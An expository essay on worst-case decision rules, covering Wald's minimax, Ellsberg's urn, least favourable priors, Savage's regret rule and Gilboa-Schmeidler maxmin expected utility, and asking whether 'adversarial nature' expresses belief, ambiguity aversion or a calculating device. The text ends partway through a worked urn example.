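# Whether an adversarial nature expresses belief, ambiguity attitude or modeling convenience

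## What does it mean to let nature choose the worst case?

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when the result depends on facts it does not know. In the standard theory, the agent puts a probability on each way the facts might turn out and takes the option with the best average result. Rival theories do without exact probabilities and rank each option by how badly it could go. Statisticians, economists, control engineers and, more recently, theorists of learning agents have built rules of this kind. They tend to explain their rules as a game in which an opponent answers each of the agent's choices with whatever is worst for the agent. The opponent is usually called nature, though in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, it is called Murphy.

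It is less clear what the opponent stands for. An agent that chooses as though nature were against it might believe that it is. It might only dislike betting at odds it does not know. Or the opponent might be a mathematical device that makes a good decision easier to find, with no counterpart in the agent's mind.

### From one prior to a set of priors

An act is an option open to the agent, and a state is a way the world might be that fixes what the act yields. Taking an umbrella is an act, rain and sunshine are states, and staying dry is an outcome. Mathematically an act *f* is a function that assigns an outcome *f(s)* to every state *s*. A utility function *u* puts a number on each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. A prior is a single probability distribution *P* over the states, which the agent holds before the evidence comes in. The expected utility of an act is then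 the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

$$E_P[u(f)] = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for choosing this way in 1954. He proved that an agent whose preferences between acts obey a list of consistency conditions chooses as if it had exactly one prior and maximised expected utility on it. One condition that matters below is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts yield the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff does not affect which act the agent prefers.

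Sometimes an agent has too little to go on to settle on one distribution. Decision theorists call this ambiguity: the agent does not know the probabilities themselves. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, kept the acts, states and utilities of the standard theory and replaced the prior with a set of priors *C*, containing every distribution that the agent treats as possible. An act now has a range of expected utilities, and their rule, maxmin expected utility, goes by the bottom of the range. The agent takes the act that solves

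$$\max_{f}\;\min_{P\in C}\;\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

They derived this formula from axioms about preference, much as Savage had derived his. If *C* contains only one prior, there is nothing to minimise over, and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If *C* contains every distribution, the minimum occurs at a distribution that makes the worst state certain. The rule then becomes the one that Abraham Wald brought into statistics around 1940, which ranks options by their utility in the worst state for each. Statisticians usually count losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so they minimise the maximum loss and call this the minimax rule.

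The formula can also describe a game with two moves. The agent picks an act *f*. Nature sees *f* and picks the distribution in *C* that makes the sum smallest, which is the worst case for that act. The agent can foresee this reply, so it picks the act whose worst case is best. Describing the formula as a game doesn't change the mathematics. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025), which explains such rules to machine-learning researchers, uses the "metaphor of a game against a malignant Nature" that moves after the agent has selected an act.

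Wald's rule puts the maximum outside the minimum, so the agent moves first and nature replies. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial by Sniedovich, gives a small case with two options and two states. Option A yields 2 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. Option B yields 4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The agent is sure of at least 2 with A but only 1 with B, so it chooses A, and nature replies with state 1. This is not an equilibrium, because B yields 4 in state 1 and the agent would switch if it could move again. If nature had to move first and the agent could see its choice, nature would do best with state 2, and the agent would choose A and get 3. The agent therefore gets 1 less when nature sees its choice before moving.

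### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The agent names a colour, someone draws a ball at random, and the agent wins a prize if the colours match. Daniel Ellsberg described this urn in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) and reported how people said they would bet, though he collected their answers informally and did not claim to have run a controlled experiment. People very frequently preferred a bet on red to a bet on black. They tended to be indifferent between black and yellow, and many preferred red to yellow even with one red ball removed, which left 29 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow.

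No single prior fits a preference for red over each of the other colours. The agent knows that red has probability 1/3. If it maximises expected utility, it prefers red to black only if black has a probability below 1/3, and the same holds for yellow. But black and yellow have a combined probability of 2/3, so they cannot both be below 1/3.

This proof depends on the agent trusting the description of the urn. Someone who suspected that it held 36 red balls and 27 of each other colour could prefer red to both with an ordinary prior. Ellsberg's second question removes this dependence. He asked people to choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow, and those who had preferred red to black commonly chose black or yellow. The first answer requires *P*(red) > *P*(black), but the second requires *P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow), which simplifies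 to *P*(black) > *P*(red). The two answers therefore contradict each other whatever the agent thinks about the number of red balls. They also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two questions differ only in whether yellow pays.

The maxmin rule is consistent with either pattern. Suppose the prize has a utility of 1 and no prize has a utility of 0, so that expected utility is the chance of winning. Let *C* contain every composition from no black balls to sixty.

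| Bet wins on | Chance with *b* black balls | Lowest chance | Where the minimum falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30/90 | 1/3 | any composition |
| black | *b*/90 | 0 | no black balls |
| yellow | (60 − *b*)/90 | 0 | no yellow balls |
| red or yellow | (90 − *b*)/90 | 1/3 | no yellow balls |
| black or yellow | 60/90 | 2/3 | any composition |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, red to yellow, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The last column shows an oddity that much of the later argument depends on. The worst-case distribution for a bet on black is an urn without black balls, and for a bet on yellow it is an urn without yellow balls. The agent is weighing both bets on the same urn, and no urn of this description can lack both colours.

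The worst case here has to be a distribution. Nature chooses the contents of the urn but does not control the draw. A rule that looked only at final payoffs would miss the pattern, because each of these bets can either win the prize or win nothing. As Ellsberg pointed out, an agent that compared the worst payoffs would be indifferent between them.

The set can also be narrower than the one in the table. Suppose the agent feels sure of at least 20 black balls and at least 20 yellow ones. The lowest chance for either colour is now 20/90, so red is still ahead at 30/90. The width of the set affects the agent's choice when red balls are taken away. The agent with the narrow set prefers red to black as long as more than 20 red balls remain. The agent with the full set prefers red down to the last red ball, choosing one chance in 61 over a worst case of none. Ellsberg expected people to switch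 to black at some point before that. As a compromise, he proposed a weighted average of an act's expected utility on the agent's best single estimate and its expected utility in the worst case. In his illustration the prize is worth 6, the best estimate gives each colour 1/3, and the estimate has a weight of one quarter. Red then scores 2 and black 0.5. If the agent grows more confident and the weight rises to three quarters, black scores 1.5. At full weight red and black score the same, and at zero weight the formula is maxmin.

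### What the opponent could stand for

Suppose an agent bets on the urn exactly as the maxmin rule prescribes. On the belief reading, the adversary represents what this agent believes the world is like. Critics of worst-case rules sometimes write this way. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, was attacking John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi objected that an agent following the worst-case rule has to judge every arrangement "as if he were sure" of ending up the worst-off person there. The words "as if" matter, because an agent can choose this way without holding the belief. In Harsanyi's everyday example, a New Yorker turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash, however unlikely he thinks a crash is. He makes the same choice as someone who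 believes the plane will crash, but by Harsanyi's description he does not believe it himself.

A real belief in an adversary could take two forms. The first, fixed pessimism, is the belief that one particular unfavourable distribution is true, whatever the agent does. For example, an agent convinced that the urn holds 5 black balls and 55 yellow ones would refuse to bet on black but would gladly bet on yellow. This agent has a single prior, so by the proof above it cannot give Ellsberg's pair of answers.

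Responsive hostility is the belief that something sets the state or the distribution against the agent in response to the agent's choice. With the urn, this would be the suspicion that an accomplice waits to hear the colour and then swaps the balls. An agent with this suspicion can consistently prefer red to black and red to yellow, since the chance of drawing black now depends on whether it has bet on black. It can maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, given its unusual theory of the urn. But it must believe that its choice affects the urn's contents, which is a substantial claim about the world. Ellsberg imagined a subject wondering whether the experimenter had rigged the urn and how the trick might work. He treated such thoughts as ordinary information that the subject could weigh in forming an estimate.

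On the attitude reading, the adversary expresses how the agent feels about not knowing the odds. This feeling is called ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones, beyond what any single prior can explain. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation of their own formula fits this reading: the subject has too little information to form one prior and so considers a set of them, and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each option by its minimum expected utility over that set. Ellsberg called the behaviour conservatism, not pessimism, and wrote that his subject "does not actually expect the worst". Such an agent has to regard every prior in *C* as a real possibility, but need not think that the urn lacks black balls or that anyone is tampering with it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, rejects the word "paranoia" for maxmin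 choosers because the agent's belief is the whole set of priors, not the worst one in it.

Bariletto and colleagues note that a larger set *C* can reflect either a more ambiguous situation or a more cautious agent. An observer who infers *C* from the agent's bets therefore cannot tell from its size alone how much of it comes from ignorance and how much from caution.

On the device reading, the adversary is a tool for computing a decision rule or proving a guarantee, and does not describe the agent's mind. *Statistical game*, an encyclopedia entry by Lyapunov, gives a practical reason for using it. Wald treated the statistician and nature as players in a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and proved for a broad class of such games that the order of moves does not affect the value once both players may randomise. In some cases the problem is easier to solve from nature's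 side, and the solution then helps the statistician find the best rule. A person who reasons this way has to accept a theorem and want a guarantee. In the urn, the guarantee is that a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in every possible composition. This holds whether the agent fears a cheat, hates unknown odds, or is convinced that there are 30 black balls and 30 yellow.

We cannot tell from the formula which of these readings is correct. Nehring points out that theorems like Gilboa and Schmeidler's compactly redescribe a class of choices without explaining them. Ellsberg's pair of answers rules out fixed pessimism but not responsive hostility, ambiguity aversion or the use of a device, since agents of all three kinds can make the same bets.

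An agent that believes in an adversary and an agent that is averse to ambiguity differ in what would show them to be mistaken. Suppose the urn in fact holds 30 black balls, and the agent bets on black a hundred times, with the ball put back after each draw. It will win about 33 times. An agent that believed an accomplice removes every black ball should not have won once, so its belief was false, and if it keeps betting as before for the same reason, it is ignoring the evidence. For the ambiguity-averse agent, as Ellsberg observed, the same draws narrow the set of distributions that still look reasonable, and its bets may change as a result. Its set can even turn out to have been wrong, if it left out the true composition. But no run of draws could show that its dislike of unknown odds was false, because a dislike is not a claim about the urn. One can still call the dislike excessive, or point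 out what the agent loses by it.

Sniedovich offers a table of ten scenarios in which one option always yields 3, while three others yield about 450 on average but drop to 0, 1 or 2 in one scenario each. The worst-case rule picks the option that always yields 3. If the agent chose it because it expected an enemy to bring about the one bad scenario, the question is whether the enemy exists. If the agent chose it out of a dislike of unknown odds, the dislike must be very strong. If an engineer used the rule as a calculating device, it should be judged by its results. The only objection then is that a guaranteed 3 was not worth giving up about 447 in average payoff, and whether that is right depends on what the engineer needed the guarantee for.

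## What did Wald mean by treating nature as an opponent?

Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for statistics in 1939, six years before he first described a statistical problem as a game. He therefore had a reason for guarding against the worst case before he introduced an opponent. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea from the 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book, which set out the whole theory.

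His subject was what a statistician should do with the results of an experiment. Data come from some probability distribution *F*, which the statistician does not know. A decision function *δ* is a complete plan: for every result that might turn up, it prescribes either a final decision or another round of observation. Its risk *r(F, δ)* is the loss that the statistician can expect from following the plan when *F* is the true distribution, including the cost of the observations. In the terms used so far, the decision function is the act and the true distribution is the state. The minimax rule picks the plan that solves

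$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{F}\; r(F,\delta)$$

A statistician with a prior over the possible distributions can average the risk of each plan over that prior and choose the plan with the lowest average, which statisticians call a Bayes solution. Wald thought that such a prior often did not exist, or that the experimenter did not know it. He wrote in 1939 that it then seemed reasonable to choose the plan with the smallest maximum risk.

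He argued the same way about a practical problem. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that statisticians made him fire far too many shells to compare two methods of firing, when an experienced officer could often see the answer early. Wald devised a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the results are clear enough. For cases where nobody knew how often the hypothesis under test would be true in the long run, he suggested minimizing the largest expected number of observations. The worst case here is a big ammunition bill, and the rule doesn't assume that an opponent is trying to cause it.

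Games may still have played a part in the idea. As Giocoli points out, Wald already knew the work of John von Neumann, who had proved the minimax theorem for games in 1928. But Wald justified the rule by the statistician's ignorance, not by nature's hostility.

### The statistician's game

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, and Wald saw that his problem had the same form as their zero-sum games for two players. His 1950 book matches the two item by item. The main entries, slightly reworded, are these:

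| Game | Statistical problem |
|---|---|
| player 1 | nature |
| player 2 | the experimenter |
| player 1's choice | the true distribution *F* |
| player 2's choice | the decision function *δ* |
| what player 2 pays player 1 | the risk *r(F, δ)* |
| a random choice by player 1 | a prior over distributions |
| player 2's best reply to that random choice | a Bayes solution |
| player 2's minimax strategy | the minimax solution |
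| player 1's minimax strategy | the least favourable prior |

For each prior, the experimenter's best plan is the one with the lowest average risk. The least favourable prior is the one that makes this lowest risk as high as possible. If nature were an opponent that had to announce its prior before the experimenter chose a plan, this prior would do the most harm.

In Wald's game each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The minimax theorem connects this game to the version in which nature moves second, after seeing the experimenter's plan. In Sniedovich's example, where A yields 2 or 3 and B yields 4 or 1, the agent gets 1 less when nature moves second than when it moves first. Randomising removes this difference. An agent that takes A with probability 3/4 expects 2.5 in both states, and if nature makes the two states equally likely, the agent expects 2.5 from either option.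 Neither side can then gain by learning the other's probabilities.

Von Neumann proved that when both players have finitely many options, each can randomize so that the opponent gains nothing by knowing the odds. Statistical problems usually have infinitely many options, and then this can fail. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who knows the other's number can win by naming a larger one. Even a random choice gives no protection, since an opponent who knows the odds can name a number so large that it almost always wins. Wald therefore devoted much of his mathematics to finding conditions under which statistical games avoid this problem. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, a paper with the same title as his later book, Wald (1949) proved several theorems about games, applied them to statistics, and showed that minimax solutions exist under rather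 weak conditions.

When the theorem holds, an experimenter who believes in the least favourable prior and one who fears an opponent with advance knowledge of the plan may well use the same decision function. We cannot tell from the plan which of them, if either, chose it. The match is not perfect, though. In Sniedovich's example, someone who believed the two states were equally likely would be indifferent between A and B, and would have no reason to choose A with probability 3/4.

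Wald did not think that nature was hostile. He remarked that his analogy seemed complete except that, while the experimenter wishes to minimise the risk, "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He added that, since the experimenter does not know nature's choice, it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did wish to maximise the risk.

This is a weak defence, and Wald's double negative suggests that he knew it. Not knowing what nature has chosen is no evidence that it has chosen badly for us. Ignorance justifies caution only with a further premise, such as a dislike of unknown odds or a need for a guarantee, and Wald did not say which he had in mind. He also did not rest the theory on this defence. He added that even someone unwilling to take this attitude would need the theory of games, because it leads to basic results about what statisticians call complete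 classes of decision functions.

### Complete classes

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads from a hundred tosses. The frequency of heads in all hundred tosses has half the expected squared error of the frequency in the first fifty, unless the coin always lands the same way, in which case both estimates are exactly right. She can therefore reject the fifty-toss estimate without a prior or a view about nature.

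A class of decision functions is complete if, for every function outside it, some function inside it never has a higher risk and sometimes has a lower one. A statistician can therefore confine her search to a complete class and lose nothing. Wald proved that, under very general conditions, the Bayes solutions, each of which is the best reply to some prior, form a complete class.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Take a plan *δ′* that is not a Bayes solution for any prior, and set up a new game in which the experimenter pays nature the difference

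$$G(F,\delta)=r(F,\delta)-r(F,\delta')$$

Because *δ′* is not a Bayes solution for any prior, the experimenter has a plan with a lower average risk than *δ′* for each prior nature might choose. So if he knows the prior before choosing a plan, he can always make the average of *G* negative. If the minimax theorem applies, he can do this without knowing the prior, because a single plan *δ₀* makes *G* negative at every *F*, which means its risk is lower than that of *δ′* whatever the truth is. *δ₀* is also a Bayes solution. It is the best reply to nature's best random choice in the new game, and it is also the best reply to that choice in the original game, because for any given prior, subtracting the risk of *δ′* changes every plan's average risk by the same amount.

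The opponent in this argument maximises the difference between two risks, one of which is the risk of a plan the statistician is about to discard. A different *δ′* would need a different opponent. It would be odd to say that the statistician believes in any of these opponents, or that they express her attitude to unknown odds. This part of Wald's work fits the device reading very well. He took the same view of the priors. In a presentation for the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Giocoli quotes, he said that they served "merely as mathematical tools" and that he was not assuming that any prior actually existed.

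### A hundred tosses of a coin

The complete-class theorem does not determine which Bayes solution to use. The minimax rule selects one, and the coin example shows what kind of prior that solution corresponds to. Let *p* be the probability of heads, *X* the number of heads in 100 tosses, and the loss the squared difference between the estimate and *p*. The natural estimate is the observed frequency, *X*/100. Its risk is *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which reaches its maximum of 1/400 when the coin is fair.

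We can try to lower this maximum by pulling the estimate towards one half. Adding *a* imaginary heads and *a* imaginary tails to the data gives the estimate (*X* + *a*)/(100 + 2*a*). Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias, which works out as

$$\frac{100\,p(1-p)+a^2(1-2p)^2}{(100+2a)^2}=\frac{a^2+(100-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(100+2a)^2}$$

With *a* = 5, the term containing *p* disappears. The estimate is then (*X* + 5)/110, and its risk is 25/12,100, or 1/484, for every coin.

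We can show that no estimate has a lower maximum risk by using a method from Wald's book, which is to find a prior whose Bayes solution has a maximum risk no higher than its average risk. Here that prior is Beta(5,5), a bell-shaped distribution centred on one half, with density proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁴. Under squared error, the Bayes solution is the average of *p* given the data, which for this prior is exactly (*X* + 5)/110. No estimate has a lower average risk under a prior than its Bayes solution, so any other estimate has an average risk of at least 1/484 under Beta(5,5). Its maximum risk cannot be lower than its average risk, so that is also at least 1/484. Hence (*X* + 5)/110 is the minimax estimate and Beta(5,5) is a least favourable prior.

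This prior is centred on a fair coin because the results of a fair coin vary most from sample to sample, which makes its bias hard to estimate. That is not pessimism in any ordinary sense. But nature would be a poor opponent if it supplied a fair coin every time, since a statistician who knew this would answer one half without looking at the data and have no loss. The prior has to be spread out for the data to matter. Against the minimax estimate, an opponent would gain nothing from choosing any particular value of *p*, because the risk is the same for all of them.

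A person's prior about a coin ought to depend on what she knows about coins, but the least favourable prior depends on how many tosses she plans to make and how she penalizes errors. For *n* tosses and squared error, that prior is equivalent to having already seen √*n*/2 heads and √*n*/2 tails.

| Planned tosses | Loss | Least favourable prior | Minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | squared error | Beta(1,1), all biases equally likely | (*X* + 1)/6 |
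| 100 | squared error | Beta(5,5) | (*X* + 5)/110 |
| 10,000 | squared error | Beta(50,50) | (*X* + 50)/10,100 |
| 100 | squared error divided by *p*(1 − *p*) | Beta(1,1) | *X*/100 |

None of these priors comes from evidence about coins. If they were beliefs, a statistician who planned to toss the coin four times would think every bias equally likely, and on deciding to toss it 10,000 times she would become fairly sure it was close to fair, before tossing it once. The last row has the same coin and the same hundred tosses as the second, but she now minds a given error more when *p* is near 0 or 1. This change flattens the prior and makes the minimax estimate equal to the observed frequency.

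Knowing that someone's estimate is a Bayes solution also doesn't reveal much about her beliefs. The observed frequency of heads is a Bayes solution too, even under ordinary squared error, for a prior on which the coin has either two heads or two tails. Under that prior, the observed frequency is always exactly right, and so is any other estimate that gives 0 after no heads in a hundred tosses and 1 after a hundred heads. Many people estimate a coin's bias by the observed frequency, but hardly any of them think the coin must have two identical sides.

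### Whether anyone could believe the prior

One can still use the least favourable prior to judge the estimate. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, summarised and generalised Wald's theory and discussed how it relates to rational behaviour. People often credit Good with the test of checking whether a minimax solution's least favourable prior is believable. If it is, a Bayesian can accept the solution. If nobody in the statistician's position could believe the prior, she is acting like a Bayesian with absurd opinions. Christopher Sims later made a similar demand of robust control in economics.

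Suppose *p* is the proportion of defective items from a factory that has usually run at about one in a hundred. The Beta(5,5) prior gives a chance of roughly one in 30,000 that *p* is below 5 per cent. An inspector who found one defective item in a sample of a hundred and used the minimax estimate would report a rate of 6/110, about 5.5 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the typical error of this estimate (the square root of its risk) is about 4.5 percentage points, against one point for the observed frequency. For an ordinary coin, the prior is too spread out. It gives better than even odds that the coin lands heads less than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the time, which few people would believe. The prior might be reasonable for a drawing pin tossed on a table, since most of us have little idea how often it lands point up.

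The minimax estimate has a lower risk than the observed frequency only when *p* lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. It does worse outside that range, but its typical error never exceeds 4.5 percentage points, while that of the observed frequency can reach 5. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where *p* is likely to lie, and looking at the prior is a convenient way to raise that question.

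Wald could have answered that the test assumes opinions about *p*, since someone able to say that Beta(5,5) is unbelievable already has them, and his rule was for people who don't. The entry *Least-favourable distribution* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics supports him about practice. It says that the distribution lets us calculate how large the average loss can get, but that people are usually guided by the wish to guard against the maximum loss. Wald's answer is convincing for the drawing pin but not for the factory, because the inspector knows something about defect rates. She could leave high values of *p* out of the problem and apply the minimax rule to the rest, which would give her a different least favourable prior and a more sensible estimate.

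### Savage's distinction between regret and income

Leonard Savage thought that the talk of a hostile nature came from a mistake about what the rule applies to. In his 1954 book he wrote that he had even heard people say that the minimax rule assumes nature to be malevolently opposed to the person deciding. He put this down to a confusion of loss with negative income, on which the worst case is simply the state that leaves the person poorest. By loss Savage meant what we now call regret: the gap between what an act earns in a state and the most that any available act could have earned there. If *I(a, s)* is the income from act *a* in state *s*, the regret is

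$$L(a,s)=\max_{a'} I(a',s)-I(a,s)$$

Consider a farmer who has to plant before she knows whether the year will be dry or wet.

| | Income, dry year | Income, wet year | Regret, dry year | Regret, wet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barley | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| wheat | 6 | 30 | 4 | 0 |

If she maximises her lowest income, she compares 10 for barley with 6 for wheat and plants barley. If she minimises her highest regret, she compares 20 for barley with 4 for wheat and plants wheat. The two rules also imply different opponents. An opponent trying to make her poor would answer wheat with a dry year. An opponent trying to maximise her regret would answer barley with a wet year, even though her barley would earn the same as in a dry year and she would only miss the chance to earn more from wheat.

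Giocoli reports that Savage, in his 1951 review of Wald's book, also objected that the income version can make evidence useless. Suppose the farmer has a free forecast that is right 99 times in 100 in either kind of year. If she plants wheat whenever it predicts rain and barley otherwise, her expected income is 9.96 in a dry year and 29.8 in a wet one. Always planting barley brings her 10 in both, so under the income rule she should ignore the forecast, however accurate it is, short of perfection. She gives up nearly 20 in wet years to avoid an expected shortfall of 0.04 in dry ones. If she follows the forecast, her highest expected regret is only 0.2, so she can use it under the regret rule.

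Savage's reply refutes the charge that a minimax chooser expects to end up poor, but it does less to defend the rule in other respects. When the best available act earns the same in every state, regret and negative income differ only by a constant, so both versions of the rule give the same advice. This is true of the coin, because a correct estimate has a loss of zero whatever *p* is. It is also true of a test in which a right verdict has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. Savage complained that Wald had not separated the two notions, but the distinction makes no difference in problems like these, and Beta(5,5) is a least favourable prior for the coin under either notion.

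The regret rule's least favourable priors also make poor sense as beliefs. For the farmer, the least favourable prior gives a dry year a probability of 5/6, at which both crops have the same expected income. If wheat came to earn 60 in a wet year instead of 30, that probability would rise to 25/27, although a better price for wheat is no reason to think a drought more likely.

Her choice can depend on a crop she does not plant. Suppose she could also grow sorghum, which earns 28 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. The highest regret is now 20 for barley, 22 for wheat and 30 for sorghum, so she switches from wheat to barley. Critics of the minimax rule called this kind of reversal a paradox. It does not occur in the income version, which recommends barley with or without sorghum.

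Ellsberg's urn shows another difference between minimising maximum regret and maximising minimum expected utility. Someone who bets on red has the most to regret if the other sixty balls are all black, since black would then have had a 2/3 chance of winning instead of 1/3. Someone who bets on black has the most to regret if there are no black balls, since red would have had a 1/3 chance instead of none. The maximum regret is 1/3 in both cases, so an agent that minimises it is indifferent between the two bets. The same is true of Ellsberg's second pair of bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who extended Wald's rule to sets of priors, use minimum expected utility instead of maximum regret. Their rule can therefore produce the preferences that Ellsberg reported, but Savage's defence of minimax does not cover it.

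Savage also defended the minimax rule without assuming a hostile nature. He thought that a single person always has some prior and so does not need the rule, but that a group whose members disagree might. In his example, Peter is certain that 55 per cent of voters backed a proposal, Paul is certain that 55 per cent opposed it, and they must make one bet together on the result. If they agree to follow the majority in a sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks the chance of losing is only about 0.0008. The worst case for the group is the one that one of its members believes in. Each can accept the plan because it overcomes the other's stubbornness at little risk. But, as Savage saw, after the count one of them will be convinced that the sample was a freak and will want to withdraw.

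Savage eventually gave up the minimax rule. According to Giocoli, he had planned in 1954 to use it to help justify the standard methods of statistics within a theory of rational action. By 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" and wrote that it had disappointed those who hoped for an almost universal way to do without priors. In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, he admitted that he had never found the justification he had promised. He objected that the rule could not replace a prior, which is different from the objection about malevolence that he had rejected in 1954. His objection also doesn't undermine the theorem on complete classes, which many later statisticians took as an argument for using priors.

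## Does the minimum in maxmin expected utility state a belief or a dislike of unknown odds?

Savage came to doubt that any rule could replace a prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept priors but allowed several, and informally explained the minimum as caution when there is too little information. Their 1989 theorem, however, is only about choices. They start from a ranking of acts and derive the set of priors from it.

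### The axioms and the theorem

The acts in the theorem can yield lotteries with known odds, so the acts can be mixed. In a half-and-half mixture of two bets on Ellsberg's urn, someone draws a ball and then flips a fair coin to decide which bet counts. If one bet is on black and the other on yellow, the agent wins with probability 1/3 however many of the sixty black or yellow balls are black, because drawing any of the sixty gives the agent a one-in-two chance of winning.

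Four of the six axioms are conventional. They require the agent to rank all acts consistently and to strictly prefer at least one act to another. A small enough change in a mixture must not overturn a strict preference, and an act that does at least as well as another in every state must rank at least as high.

Certainty-independence concerns mixtures with a constant act, which yields the same lottery in every state. If the agent prefers *f* to *g*, it must still do so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant act. The standard independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, and Ellsberg's pattern violates it. If a maxmin agent considers every composition of the urn possible, it values a bet on red at 1/3 and a bet on black at 0. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses the order. The mixture of red and yellow is worth 1/6, its value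 when there are no yellow balls, while the mixture of black and yellow is worth a certain 1/3. Mixing each bet half and half with a lottery that wins half the time whatever the colour keeps red ahead, by 5/12 to 1/4. The order reverses only in the first case because a bet on yellow hedges a bet on black, which a constant act can't do. Gilboa and Schmeidler objected to the standard axiom because it ignores hedging.

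Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them, which acts as a hedge, at least as much as either one. The agent above values black and yellow at 0 each and their mixture at 1/3.

The theorem states that a ranking satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set of priors *C* such that the agent weakly prefers *f* to *g* if and only if

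$$\min_{P\in C}\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\;\ge\;\min_{P\in C}\sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the agent prefers at least one option to another, *C* is unique too.

The proof derives the priors from the values the agent gives to acts. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same amount of utility in every state adds that amount to an act's value, and that doubling every utility doubles the value. Together with uncertainty aversion, it also implies that a half-and-half mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. The value is therefore a concave function of the utilities, and a concave function with these properties is the minimum of a family of expected-utility formulas, each with its own prior. For each act, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct a prior that gives this act exactly the value the agent gives it,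 and gives no other act less than the agent does. They then add all mixtures of these priors and the limits of those mixtures.

Except for the priors added only to fill out the set, each prior is included because it is the worst case for some act. The set contains the urn without black balls because the agent values a bet on black at zero, and nobody has asked the agent whether it thinks such an urn is possible.

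Filling in the gaps also loses information. An agent that is sure the sixty balls are all of one colour, but doesn't know which, bets exactly like an agent that considers every split between black and yellow possible, because the lowest expected utility always occurs at one end of the range. The theorem assigns both agents the same set, which includes an even split that the first agent has ruled out.

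Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted the set of priors in two ways. In the first, the set represents personal belief, which extends the Bayesian theory from one prior to several. In the second, the set contains the distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, and the axioms imply Wald's minimax rule for losses. Under this second interpretation, the set is part of the problem and need not describe the agent's opinions.

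### Ellsberg's conservative subject

Ellsberg gave a fuller account of what such an agent might be thinking. His subject has already weighed all the evidence and reached a best estimate of the odds, and then asks how far to trust it. The subject cannot adjust the estimate to reflect the answer, because the estimate already includes everything he knows about the odds. Ellsberg says the subject may suspect that his best guess would change almost hourly with his mood, while the worst expectation that still looks reasonable seems more solid. This is why Ellsberg takes a weighted average of the expectation under the best estimate and the worst reasonable expectation.

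The same formula can be written as a set of weights on the colours. In Ellsberg's illustration, where the best estimate counts for a quarter, a subject considering a bet on black gives black a weight of 1/12 and yellow 7/12. When he considers a bet on red or yellow, he gives black 7/12 and yellow 1/12. If these weights were probabilities, his opinion of the urn would depend on which bet he was considering. Ellsberg accepted that the formula could also describe a true pessimist, whose beliefs do shift this way, but the conservative subject he had in mind only acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than he thinks it is.

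The formula fits both descriptions, so Ellsberg drew on the explanations people gave him. In his version of the typical one, the speaker says that the expectation from betting on black might be anything from 0 to 4 and, "to be on the safe side", assumes that it is closer to 0. Ellsberg also imagines a follower of Savage objecting that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so the subject is counting them twice. The subject replies that he would back his best judgement if they were betting pennies, but that when the stakes are important he also wants to know how much he might expect to lose.

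This reply is good evidence against the belief reading, at least for someone who would give it, because a person who thought the urn was stacked against him would think so at any stakes. But the maxmin formula doesn't capture the reply. Under certainty-independence, shrinking all the utilities in the same proportion leaves every preference unchanged, so the agent is as cautious at small stakes as at large ones.

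### Two agents who make the same bets

The urn shows why bets alone can't separate what an agent thinks possible from how cautious it is. Suppose one agent considers every share of black balls from 0 to 2/3 possible, and gives the worst expected utility in that range a weight of 3/4 and the best a weight of 1/4. Another agent considers only shares from 1/6 to 1/2 (15 to 45 black balls) possible, and uses only the worst expected utility in that range.

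| Bet wins on | Worst case, 0 to 60 black balls | Best case, 0 to 60 black balls | 3/4 worst + 1/4 best | Worst case, 15 to 45 black balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last two columns agree for every act on this urn, including acts with different prizes for different colours. Let the utilities be *r* on red, *b* on black and *y* on yellow, and let *q* be the share of black balls. The expected utility is

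$$\frac{r}{3}+b\,q+y\left(\frac{2}{3}-q\right)$$

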